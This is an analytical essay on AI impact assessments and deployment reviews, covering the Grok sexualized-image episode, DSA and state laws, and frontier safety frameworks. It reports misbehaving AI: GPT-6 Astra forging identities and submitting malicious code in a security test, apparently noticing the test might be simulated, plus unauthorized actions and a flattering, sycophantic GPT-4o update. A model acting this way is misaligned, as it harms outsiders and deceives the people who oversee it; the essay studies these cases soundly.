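Critics doubt that assessments capture the harms people suffer. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish a harm from an "impact", the version of the harm that assessors define so that they can evaluate it. They warn that organisations will choose impacts that are easy for them to understand but far removed from people's experience.

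The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that lets its face recognition be up to 10% less accurate for young Black women than for older white men. The company can meet this limit without learning anything about the distress or financial losses of the people its system keeps failing to recognise. The FAA's 24-hour noise average had the same weakness in Phoenix.

One reply is that officials can't compare two options without measuring something, and even a crude measure can reveal a large harm, as the FAA's noise forecast did. The people who will be affected could also help choose the measure.

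In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the law professor Andrew Selbst (2021) argues that regulators have to rely on the firms they regulate, because only the firms know enough about their own systems. Firms want to make money and avoid being sued, so they will tend to turn an open question about harm into a procedure that their lawyers can approve. This applies to the banks and insurers covered by article 27, and to some extent to government departments, which also want to avoid bad publicity. Canada's 80% rule seems to encourage this, since a department just short of 62 points can get a lower impact level by documenting one more process.

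Selbst still supports assessments because even a grudging one leaves a record of what a firm tested and decided, which regulators can use to write better rules. He also expects the habit of assessment to change how engineers think over time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* also defends assessments as a useful step from principles to practice, drawing on a trial in British healthcare. But Das and colleagues found that Canada's register described the technology and left out how much discretion staff had, how they were trained and how they dealt with uncertain results. They warn of a "performative compliance exercise" that lets people see the systems but not contest them.

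Affected people often have no part in the process. Canadian departments have to say whether they consulted the clients or communities their system will harm, but they can answer no and give a reason. Article 27 does not require consultation, and the Act's preamble suggests only that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups "where appropriate". For systems that could do serious harm, consultation is one of the few ways to learn about effects that no database records. It takes time and money, however, and would be excessive for software that sorts routine forms.

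There is little direct evidence on whether assessments change decisions, and studies of older kinds of government assessment are not encouraging. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of the research, found criticism in several studies that assessments were done after the main decisions. Some health assessments never reached the decision-makers because they were not finished in time.

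*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. A front-page newspaper article about the pilot appeared during the assessment. Young and Kneese treat how an organisation responds to the evidence as the most important question about any assessment. Press coverage makes that response harder to interpret, because a city may change its plans to stop bad press rather than because of what the assessors found.

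A stronger test would compare similar systems with and without an assessment, but there seems to be no such study. Canada could produce useful evidence with little extra work. Departments already complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, but they have to publish only the final version. Publishing both would show what had changed in between, though not whether the assessment caused the change. If a department's two versions were always identical, that would suggest it had learned little from the assessment.

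### When an update needs a new assessment

Canadian departments must review each assessment on a regular schedule that they set, and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems in Levels III and IV, and for those that handle many cases or work in fast-changing conditions.

The government's guide gives examples of updates that do and do not count as significant:

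| New assessment needed | No new assessment needed |
|---|---|
| Better analytical capabilities | Routine maintenance and security patches |
| A different population of clients | Retraining that does not significantly affect the system's analysis |
| Use for a related or different service | Moving the system unchanged to another host |

These examples suit changes that affect clients, but they could miss an update that harms other people. Moving a system to a different data centre doesn't affect applicants, but it can make a large difference to people who breathe the exhaust from the power plants that supply it, as Han and colleagues found when they compared sites for training a large AI model. Most government software uses far less electricity than training such a model, so the harm would usually be small. But the questionnaire includes a question about the environmental effects of running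 the system, and a move could make the original answer wrong.

The guide's examples of changes that require a new assessment include a change in the population of clients, but not a change in who else is affected. Suppose the gun-licensing software first handled renewals for target shooters and then, after retraining, recommended more approvals for people in crowded apartment blocks. If the department decided that its analysis had not changed significantly, it could wait for the next scheduled review, even though many more neighbours would now be at risk.

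Article 27, as written, handles this case better. A deployer has to update its assessment if it considers that any of the required information is out of date, and that information includes the groups likely to be affected. New neighbours at risk would be a reason to update even if the software and its clients stayed the same. But the deployer decides whether anything has changed, and it may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the company that supplied the system. A deployer that left the neighbours out of its first assessment has no reason to notice that there are now more of them, unless one complains.

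## Grok's image editing and the people in the pictures

xAI, the company behind the gas turbines in Southaven, also makes the chatbot Grok, and in January 2026 it owned the social network X. Grok has a public account on X that responds to users' requests. On December 29, 2025, X released a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many users turned it on photographs of other people, mostly women and sometimes children, to undress them or pose them sexually. Grok's account then posted the results in public.

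People without an account on X could appear in these pictures, because anyone can post a photograph of someone else. Some of those pictured did use X and had accepted its terms, but they had not agreed to these edits. Each picture harmed a particular person whom friends and colleagues could recognise, whereas the harm in the earlier cases was spread over a street, a flight path or a county.

### From release to restriction

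The misuse began before the new feature. In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's own website, and users increasingly asked Grok's account on X to undress people, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics. The table combines the brief's timeline with dates from Newswav and from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

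| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 28 | Grok's account posts an "apology" for sexualized images of two young girls |
| December 29 | X releases the photo-editing feature |
| December 31 | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| January 2 | French authorities open an investigation |
| January 3 | Musk warns users who make illegal content |
| January 8–9 | X limits image creation by Grok's account to paying users |
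| January 14–15 | X says it has stopped the account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing |

If these dates are right, X released the feature one day after a public admission that Grok's safeguards had failed to protect children.

Musk's posts seem to have mattered more than the release. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before them and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days after. Women soon began to object in public. "I didn't give you my permission," one wrote on January 5 about a picture of herself.

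The paywall greatly reduced the number of images, but paying users could still use the feature. Verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to nearly all. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by January 13–14, so X could evidently block most such images once it tried.

Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found material there that was far more explicit than the pictures on X, and reported that on January 20 Grok could still produce sexualized images of individuals.

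### Three counts of the images

The most widely quoted estimate, from the British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between December 29 and January 8. It used an AI tool to help classify them, and counted an image as sexualized if it showed, for example, a person in a sexual position or in underwear or swimwear.

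The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's results. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualized, and 101 of these seemed to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 images, which gives estimated totals of 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 that seemed to show children.

The published table has no margin of error, but the sample size implies one. For a share p in a random sample of n images, the 95% margin is:

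1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a proportion of 0.65 in a sample of 20,000, the margin of error is 0.66 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification mistakes could affect the total much more than chance. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), a news report on the study, reports an F1 score of 95% for the AI tool. This score combines the share of flagged images that are sexualized with the share of sexualized images that the tool flags. The true total would be about 2.7 million if every mistake was a false alarm, and about 3.3 million if every mistake was a missed image. The figure for children is even less certain, because someone had to judge their ages from their appearance.

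Two other groups made counts of their own.

| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the images examined | December 29 – January 8 | January 1–7 | December 25 – January 1 |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualized image of anyone | Sexualized image of a woman | Anyone in minimal clothing |
| Share of images | 65% | 41% | 53% |
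| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million, over nine days | – |

The totals differ so much mainly because the groups counted different things. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, so 43% of all its images showed women in minimal clothing. CCDH's figure for women alone was almost 2 million, also around 43%. The share for women is therefore a little over 40% in all three counts.

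None of the counts measured consent, so CCDH's total would include a swimwear picture that someone requested of himself. Such cases were probably a minority, since AI Forensics found that 95% of posts addressed to Grok were replies to other people's posts. The counts also don't show how many people appeared in the pictures, so a hundred pictures of one woman count the same as one picture each of a hundred women. They don't show how many others saw the pictures either. Both numbers matter more to the harm than the number of files.

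X and xAI did not answer the New York Times's request for comment, and there seems to be no company count to compare with these. X has also made outside research harder. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked work on such images by AlgorithmWatch, where he leads technical research. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier collection of data from X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January 2026.

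### What the company could see

X had better information than any of these researchers because it held every request, image and user report. AI Forensics had to collect its sample from outside, but it published its first findings on January 5, four days after the sample ended. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) describes using Google's Gemini to estimate ages. X could have run a similar check every day from the start.

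Usage records would also have shown who made the most requests. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* looked at the 20 most prolific Grok users and found that six had joined X in 2025. New accounts were sending large numbers of sexualized requests, although several of the heaviest users had older accounts. The centre recommends monitoring high-volume users and temporarily restricting new accounts that send many such requests.

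User reports would have been a slower and less complete signal. A woman can report a picture only if she knows about it, and she may be among the last to find out if she has no account. Reports also did not reliably get images removed. By January 15, 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and direct links still opened some images after X had taken down the posts.

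xAI had recognised the risk in writing by signing the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits it to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But internal documents suggested that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

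Ordinary measures of success would have counted the harmful images as growth. The number of images the feature made rose from about 35,000 a day to about 490,000. Sexualized images of women made up 41% of the total, so a filter that removed only those would have cut the number to about 290,000. Managers who judged the feature by its output would have seen a two-fifths drop in use. Engagement has the same flaw, because a furious reply from the woman in the picture also counts. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other events may have contributed to the record.

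An A/B test would have been no better, because it would have shown that people with the feature used Grok more but recorded nothing about the people in the photographs.

French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. This remains a suspicion, and the usage figures would have looked good whether or not anyone intended the harm.

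### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted quickly but have been much slower to impose penalties. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12, and California's attorney general opened an investigation two days later.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X under the Online Safety Act on January 12. One issue is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). On February 3, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. It then announced tests of X and Grok with its own accounts and devices. This timeline is from Digital Policy Alert (2026).

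In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It set aside the duties specific to children after X fixed a gap Ofcom had found in X's age checks, which had let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued even a provisional decision, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

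Much of the British law covers what people encounter on a platform, so it protects viewers. But X must also manage the risk that people will use its service to commit offences such as intimate image abuse, and that duty protects women who have never used the site. Once X knows of illegal images, it must take them down swiftly.

EU law likewise requires platforms to remove illegal content promptly after someone notifies them. Both duties apply after publication, when other people may have copied the picture. X also blocks known intimate images by comparing digital fingerprints, but a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file until someone finds and reports it.

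A person who wants compensation has to sue. Vergnolle links to lawsuits that accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of failing to build "industry-standard guardrails". These allegations don't establish how much a person in an altered picture could recover. AI Forensics concluded in January that victims in the EU had "no clear path to remedy", because the AI Act creates no right to damages and nobody had tested whether the EU's new product liability rules would apply.

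### Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

The EU already had a rule for features like this one. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to identify and assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and also before they deploy a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find.

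The systemic risks in article 34 include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and gender-based violence, whether or not the victim uses the platform. In this respect the article is broader than Canada's questionnaire, whose questions are mostly about clients. Article 34 also applies before release, when changes are easiest to make.

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings against X, which it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the investigation covers whether X completed a separate risk assessment and sent it to the Commission before deployment. At the start of December, the case was still open and the Commission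 had not found a breach. However, one official told reporters that X's remedies had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

X has published three annual risk assessments, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". AI Forensics notes that X did name generative AI in general as a significant source of risk, which makes it harder to explain why X did not assess its own chatbot.

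Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok, even if X were to call it a separate product from another company, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. Her argument is strongest for Grok's public account, which posted its pictures on X. AI Forensics considered Grok's own app and website outside the DSA, and both stayed open after X restricted the account.

The article also leaves the platform to judge first whether a feature is likely to have a critical impact. A company that never studies a feature has little reason to expect such an impact, and so will not do the extra assessment. The Commission can correct this only afterwards. In January it ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and these should show whether anyone assessed the feature before December 29.

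Ten months without a finding is not unusual. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on scam advertisements on December 3, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It faulted Meta for an inadequate risk assessment as well as weak safeguards. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes similar preliminary findings about TikTok's recommendations, which the Commission made a month earlier. Failing to assess a risk can therefore be a breach in itself, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But a woman whose picture spread in January has had to wait all year for the Commission to say whether X broke the law.

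### The EU ban on nudification apps

On December 2, 2026, the EU began to apply an amendment to the AI Act that bans AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban, also an amendment to the Act, covers child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions under which both bans apply.

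- A company that provides a system breaks the ban if such images are the system's intended purpose.
- It also breaks the ban if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that it observes or that people report.
- An organisation or person who uses someone else's system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such images.

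Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

Only the consent of the person in the picture counts, not the user's acceptance of the terms. Under the second condition, a provider also cannot defend itself by saying it intended the product for another use. The ban requires the provider to prevent this risk, whereas the AI Act's rights assessment only requires certain organisations to describe a risk.

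The ban would probably have applied to the nude images from Grok's app and website, but it is less clear whether it would have covered most of the pictures on X. CCDH and AI Forensics counted pictures of people in swimwear and underwear, which may show no intimate parts or explicit activity. AI Forensics had warned in January against definitions this narrow, giving the example of an image edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

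Enforcement of the EU ban has started badly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on December 3, one day into the ban. In the week before the ban, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). It is too early to judge the law, but small anonymous websites will be harder to fine than X.

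### Are the users responsible?

On January 3, Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI's terms likewise make users responsible for what they generate. The principle is reasonable, since we do not usually blame camera makers for what people photograph. The users chose the photographs and knew what they were asking for, and punishing them may deter others.

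The comparison with a camera fails because Grok's account made the pictures and published them itself. AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough, and users did not have to get around any safeguards. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch sensibly proposes that someone who removes a model's safeguards and misuses it should be liable instead of the model's provider. By this standard, xAI would have a good defence if a user had defeated a working filter, but not for the millions of images Grok made on request.

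Contract terms can't settle the matter either, because they can divide responsibility between xAI and its users, but the woman in the picture never agreed to them. Musk's warning covered only illegal content, and a bikini picture that may be legal in some countries can still humiliate the person it shows.

Prevention is also much easier for the company. To punish users, X or the police would have to review an enormous number of requests and identify the people behind anonymous accounts, after the pictures were public. The paywall may help identify them, because paying users leave a record. By contrast, X cut the share of revealing images from about half to under a tenth in roughly two weeks. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the ban, said that most AI providers already had preventive measures and would face minimal costs, according to Tech Policy Press'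 *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

Filters do block some harmless requests, such as a swimwear designer's, and AI Forensics accepts that no provider can eliminate every harmful output. This is a reason to judge a company by its safeguards and how fast it reacted, rather than by whether a single bad image got through. X released the feature the day after its chatbot's apology, and took more than two weeks to announce that it had blocked the most common misuse.

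## What frontier AI deployment reviews count today

A deployment review is the set of checks that a developer or authority makes before an AI model or feature is released. The most detailed reviews cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that describes the dangers the company looks for and how it will respond. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card with its test results.

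These reviews protect non-users from a few kinds of disaster but do much less about small costs spread over many people, such as the noise and traffic described in earlier sections.

### Severe harm in the companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. In a second document, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

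The other two companies have similar aims. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for published Risk Reports and their review by outside experts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks" from powerful models and supplements Google's other safety practices.

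Most victims of such disasters would be non-users. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help may never have used a chatbot. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI requires a danger to be plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, as well as severe. Extra traffic on side streets would be neither severe nor novel, however many streets it affected.

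The companies disagree about persuasion. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called that argument "entirely unpersuasive". That September, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Persuasion can do great damage through small effects on many people. A chatbot that changed the votes of 1% of the electorate could decide a close election, which would affect everyone, including people who had never used it.

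### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, describes a model that reached the framework's highest level of danger in cybersecurity. Many of its tests concern the person using the model and check whether Astra gives sound health advice, makes factual errors or takes enough care with teenagers. Others protect people outside the conversation by checking whether Astra refuses to help with fraud or a violent attack.

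One set of tests runs the model in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software, and counts the unintended results. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks tricky, so the rates of unintended results do not predict how often they occur in ordinary use. The table shows results under the standard instructions, which tell the model when to ask the user for approval.

| Unintended result | GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier model) | GPT-6 Astra |
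|---|---|---|
| Any | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Disruption of a service | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Any of these could hurt a non-user, such as a customer whose records leak. But for transactions and messages, the test is whether the model had permission. An email that the user approves passes, however much trouble it causes the recipient.

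OpenAI also rated Astra's behaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks based on its employees' past work. The second-highest severity level covers behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Astra reached that level 34 times, compared with 73 for the earlier model. A user has no reason to object to an action that helps him at a stranger's expense, so this scale would probably miss such actions.

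For the same card, the UK government's AI Security Institute directly tested Astra's behaviour towards outsiders. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked unrelated software projects, for example by inventing fake identities to win developers' trust and submitting malicious code. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more clearly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave differently in reality.

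This shows that a developer can test for harm to people outside the conversation, but the test covers deliberate attacks, not harm that arises as a by-product of a system doing what its users want.

Companies also sometimes make a product less useful to protect others. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards will block some honest researchers, which Anthropic accepts in order to protect people who might otherwise be harmed.

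### How California and New York define a catastrophe

State laws now require some of these reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. This helps explain why the two state laws are similarly narrow.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their assessments of "catastrophic risk" when they release a new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a "single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

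- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

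An invented example shows what this definition leaves out. Suppose an update makes a popular AI model read many more web pages before it answers a question. Users get better answers. The owners of 40 million small websites each pay $3 a month more for hosting, because the model keeps loading their pages. The yearly cost is:

40,000,000 × $3 × 12 = $1.44 billion

The total passes $1 billion in the ninth month. Even if a court treated the extra bills as lost property, the loss would come from billions of separate page loads rather than a single incident. A lawyer might argue that releasing the update was the incident, but reading public web pages is not on the list of dangerous acts either. The law would cover the model stealing $1.1 billion from a bank in one night without human oversight, although that loss would be smaller.

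Deaths can fall outside the definition in the same way. Han and colleagues attributed 433 early deaths in 2023 to US data centres, more than eight times the legal threshold of 50, though that figure covers a whole industry for a year. Even if one company's frontier model accounted for more than 50 of them, they would not count, because running a data centre is not one of the listed acts.

The narrow definition makes sense for a law about emergencies. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and could do little about hosting bills. Both laws leave other legal duties in place, so the Clean Air Act still covers air pollution. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers narrowed the bill, for example by excluding falls in share value.

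These laws give non-users a few rights. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Developers must also publish a way for any "natural person" to contact them, so a website owner could complain about the bills, but the developer does not have to reply. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Neither law compensates people who suffer harm.

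### Broader wording in the EU, and an unpublished US framework

The EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models concern "systemic risk", which can arise from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no dollar threshold and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. A cost to 40 million website owners could arguably qualify because of the model's reach.

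The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories have to identify any other risks themselves, so a company can overlook a diffuse harm because it never studied it. The same can happen under article 34 of the Digital Services Act.

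At the federal level, the United States has only a voluntary framework, which an executive order called for in June 2026. It gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about it, so the public can't compare its definition of harm with the others.

### A survey of developers' reports

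Developers can test for more than the law requires. To find out how often they do, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each report on seven topics:

- 0 if it did not mention an evaluation;
- 1 if it mentioned one vaguely;
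- 2 if it gave concrete results but little about the method;
- 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the results in context.

Developers' evaluations averaged 0.77, and outsiders' averaged 2.64. The difference comes partly from how the researchers chose their sources. They found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias was included because it had evaluated bias. A developer's release report was included whatever it covered, and got a zero for every topic it left out.

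The comparison between topics is more informative. The table shows average scores for four companies' release reports.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
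| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Financial costs | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Working conditions of data workers | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The two topics that mainly concern non-users are environmental costs and the conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Scores for both are low, apart from Meta's environmental reporting. Only about 8% of all developers' release reports mentioned data workers.

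Environmental reporting has become worse. Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages work out to about 1.7 for models released in 2022 and 0.2 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. The mix of companies changed in between, but the researchers also found declines within individual companies.

Outsiders can't easily fill this gap. Anyone can test a published model for bias, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used and where. One interviewee told the researchers that some computing providers won't reveal a data centre's zip code. Without the location, nobody can estimate the health damage from the electricity the data centre uses.

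The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the tests were. They also end in 2025, so they don't cover the latest system cards. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on society as a whole, such as inequality and changes in people's work, because these depend on how people use a model. So even this broad survey has no category for something like traffic on a residential street.

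### The GPT-4o update that users liked

An update can also pass its tests because they measure the wrong thing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

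OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually open about how this happened. The company had put the update through four kinds of checks:

- automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding;
- conversations with experienced staff;
- safety tests, which focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do;
- an A/B test with a small number of users.

The automated tests looked good, and people in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' response and launched the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

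Part of the problem was that OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of both the update's training and the A/B test that evaluated it. These ratings tend to favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in the test.

The harm here fell mainly on users, though a partner or colleague may have suffered from some of the impulsive decisions. OpenAI noticed within three days, with the help of user feedback. It would probably have taken much longer to notice a harm to non-users, because they can't rate the model's responses.

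OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results are good, and to give more weight to evidence that is hard to quantify. The promise was about how the model treats users, but complaints from non-users are evidence of this kind too.

### Which updates need a new review

The faulty GPT-4o update combined several changes to an existing model. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI expected the update's effects to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

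California's law requires a new report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Each large developer decides what counts as substantial and has to describe in its framework how it does so. A developer that judges every change separately could miss the combined effect of several small ones, as OpenAI did.

A company may also rely on what it already knows about a similar model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) notes that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk (the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend). This comparison is reasonable for dangers that depend on a model's capabilities, since a weaker model is unlikely to be better at designing a weapon.

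It doesn't work for costs that depend on how much people use a model. Suppose a developer releases a cheaper, slightly weaker model that reads as many web pages per question as the old one. If people ask it ten times as many questions, it will cost website owners about ten times as much.

OpenAI has sometimes updated a system card when the product changed but the model did not. On September 29, 2026, it added an appendix to Astra's card about dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra. For non-users, updating the card when the product changes is better than updating it only for a new model, because an agent that works all day can affect many more people than a chatbot that only responds to questions. But growth in the number of users would not require a new report under California's law, because it changes neither the model nor the product. A harm that appears only with mass use, like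 traffic from a navigation app, could therefore grow for years without a new report.

### Why developers keep the scope narrow

Google DeepMind explains that its framework should "address risks in proportion to their severity", with the strictest controls for the most critical threats. A company with few expert testers should certainly prioritize epidemics over hosting bills. However, the harm to each victim is a poor guide to the total harm. In the website example, no owner loses more than $36 a year, but the losses add up across owners.

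Another reason is that many social effects are hard to measure. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, who complained of a lack of good tests and of staff to run them. This is a fair point about privacy and working conditions, where reliable methods are scarce, but it is less convincing for environmental costs, which developers reported in more detail in 2022 than in 2025. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies didn't want to look bad. Another said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

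Developers can also argue that they don't know how customers will use a general-purpose model. A bank that builds a service on the model can better study the effects on the bank's neighbours or borrowers. This argument is strong when another company runs the product, but weak for ChatGPT or dots, because OpenAI runs them itself and can see how people use them, much as X could see every request to Grok.

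A harm that a framework omits may still get attention elsewhere in the company. OpenAI left persuasion to its "wider safety stack", meaning its other rules and safeguards, and Google has responsibility practices outside its framework.

But the framework has a legal force that the other practices lack. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and from January New York can too. A company therefore can't be fined under these laws for neglecting a harm that its framework leaves out. The company also makes most of the judgments about risk itself. frontierrisk's review of the latest version of Google DeepMind's framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several improvements but found that the company still relied on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

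## A deployment review that counts non-users, worked through for an AI agent

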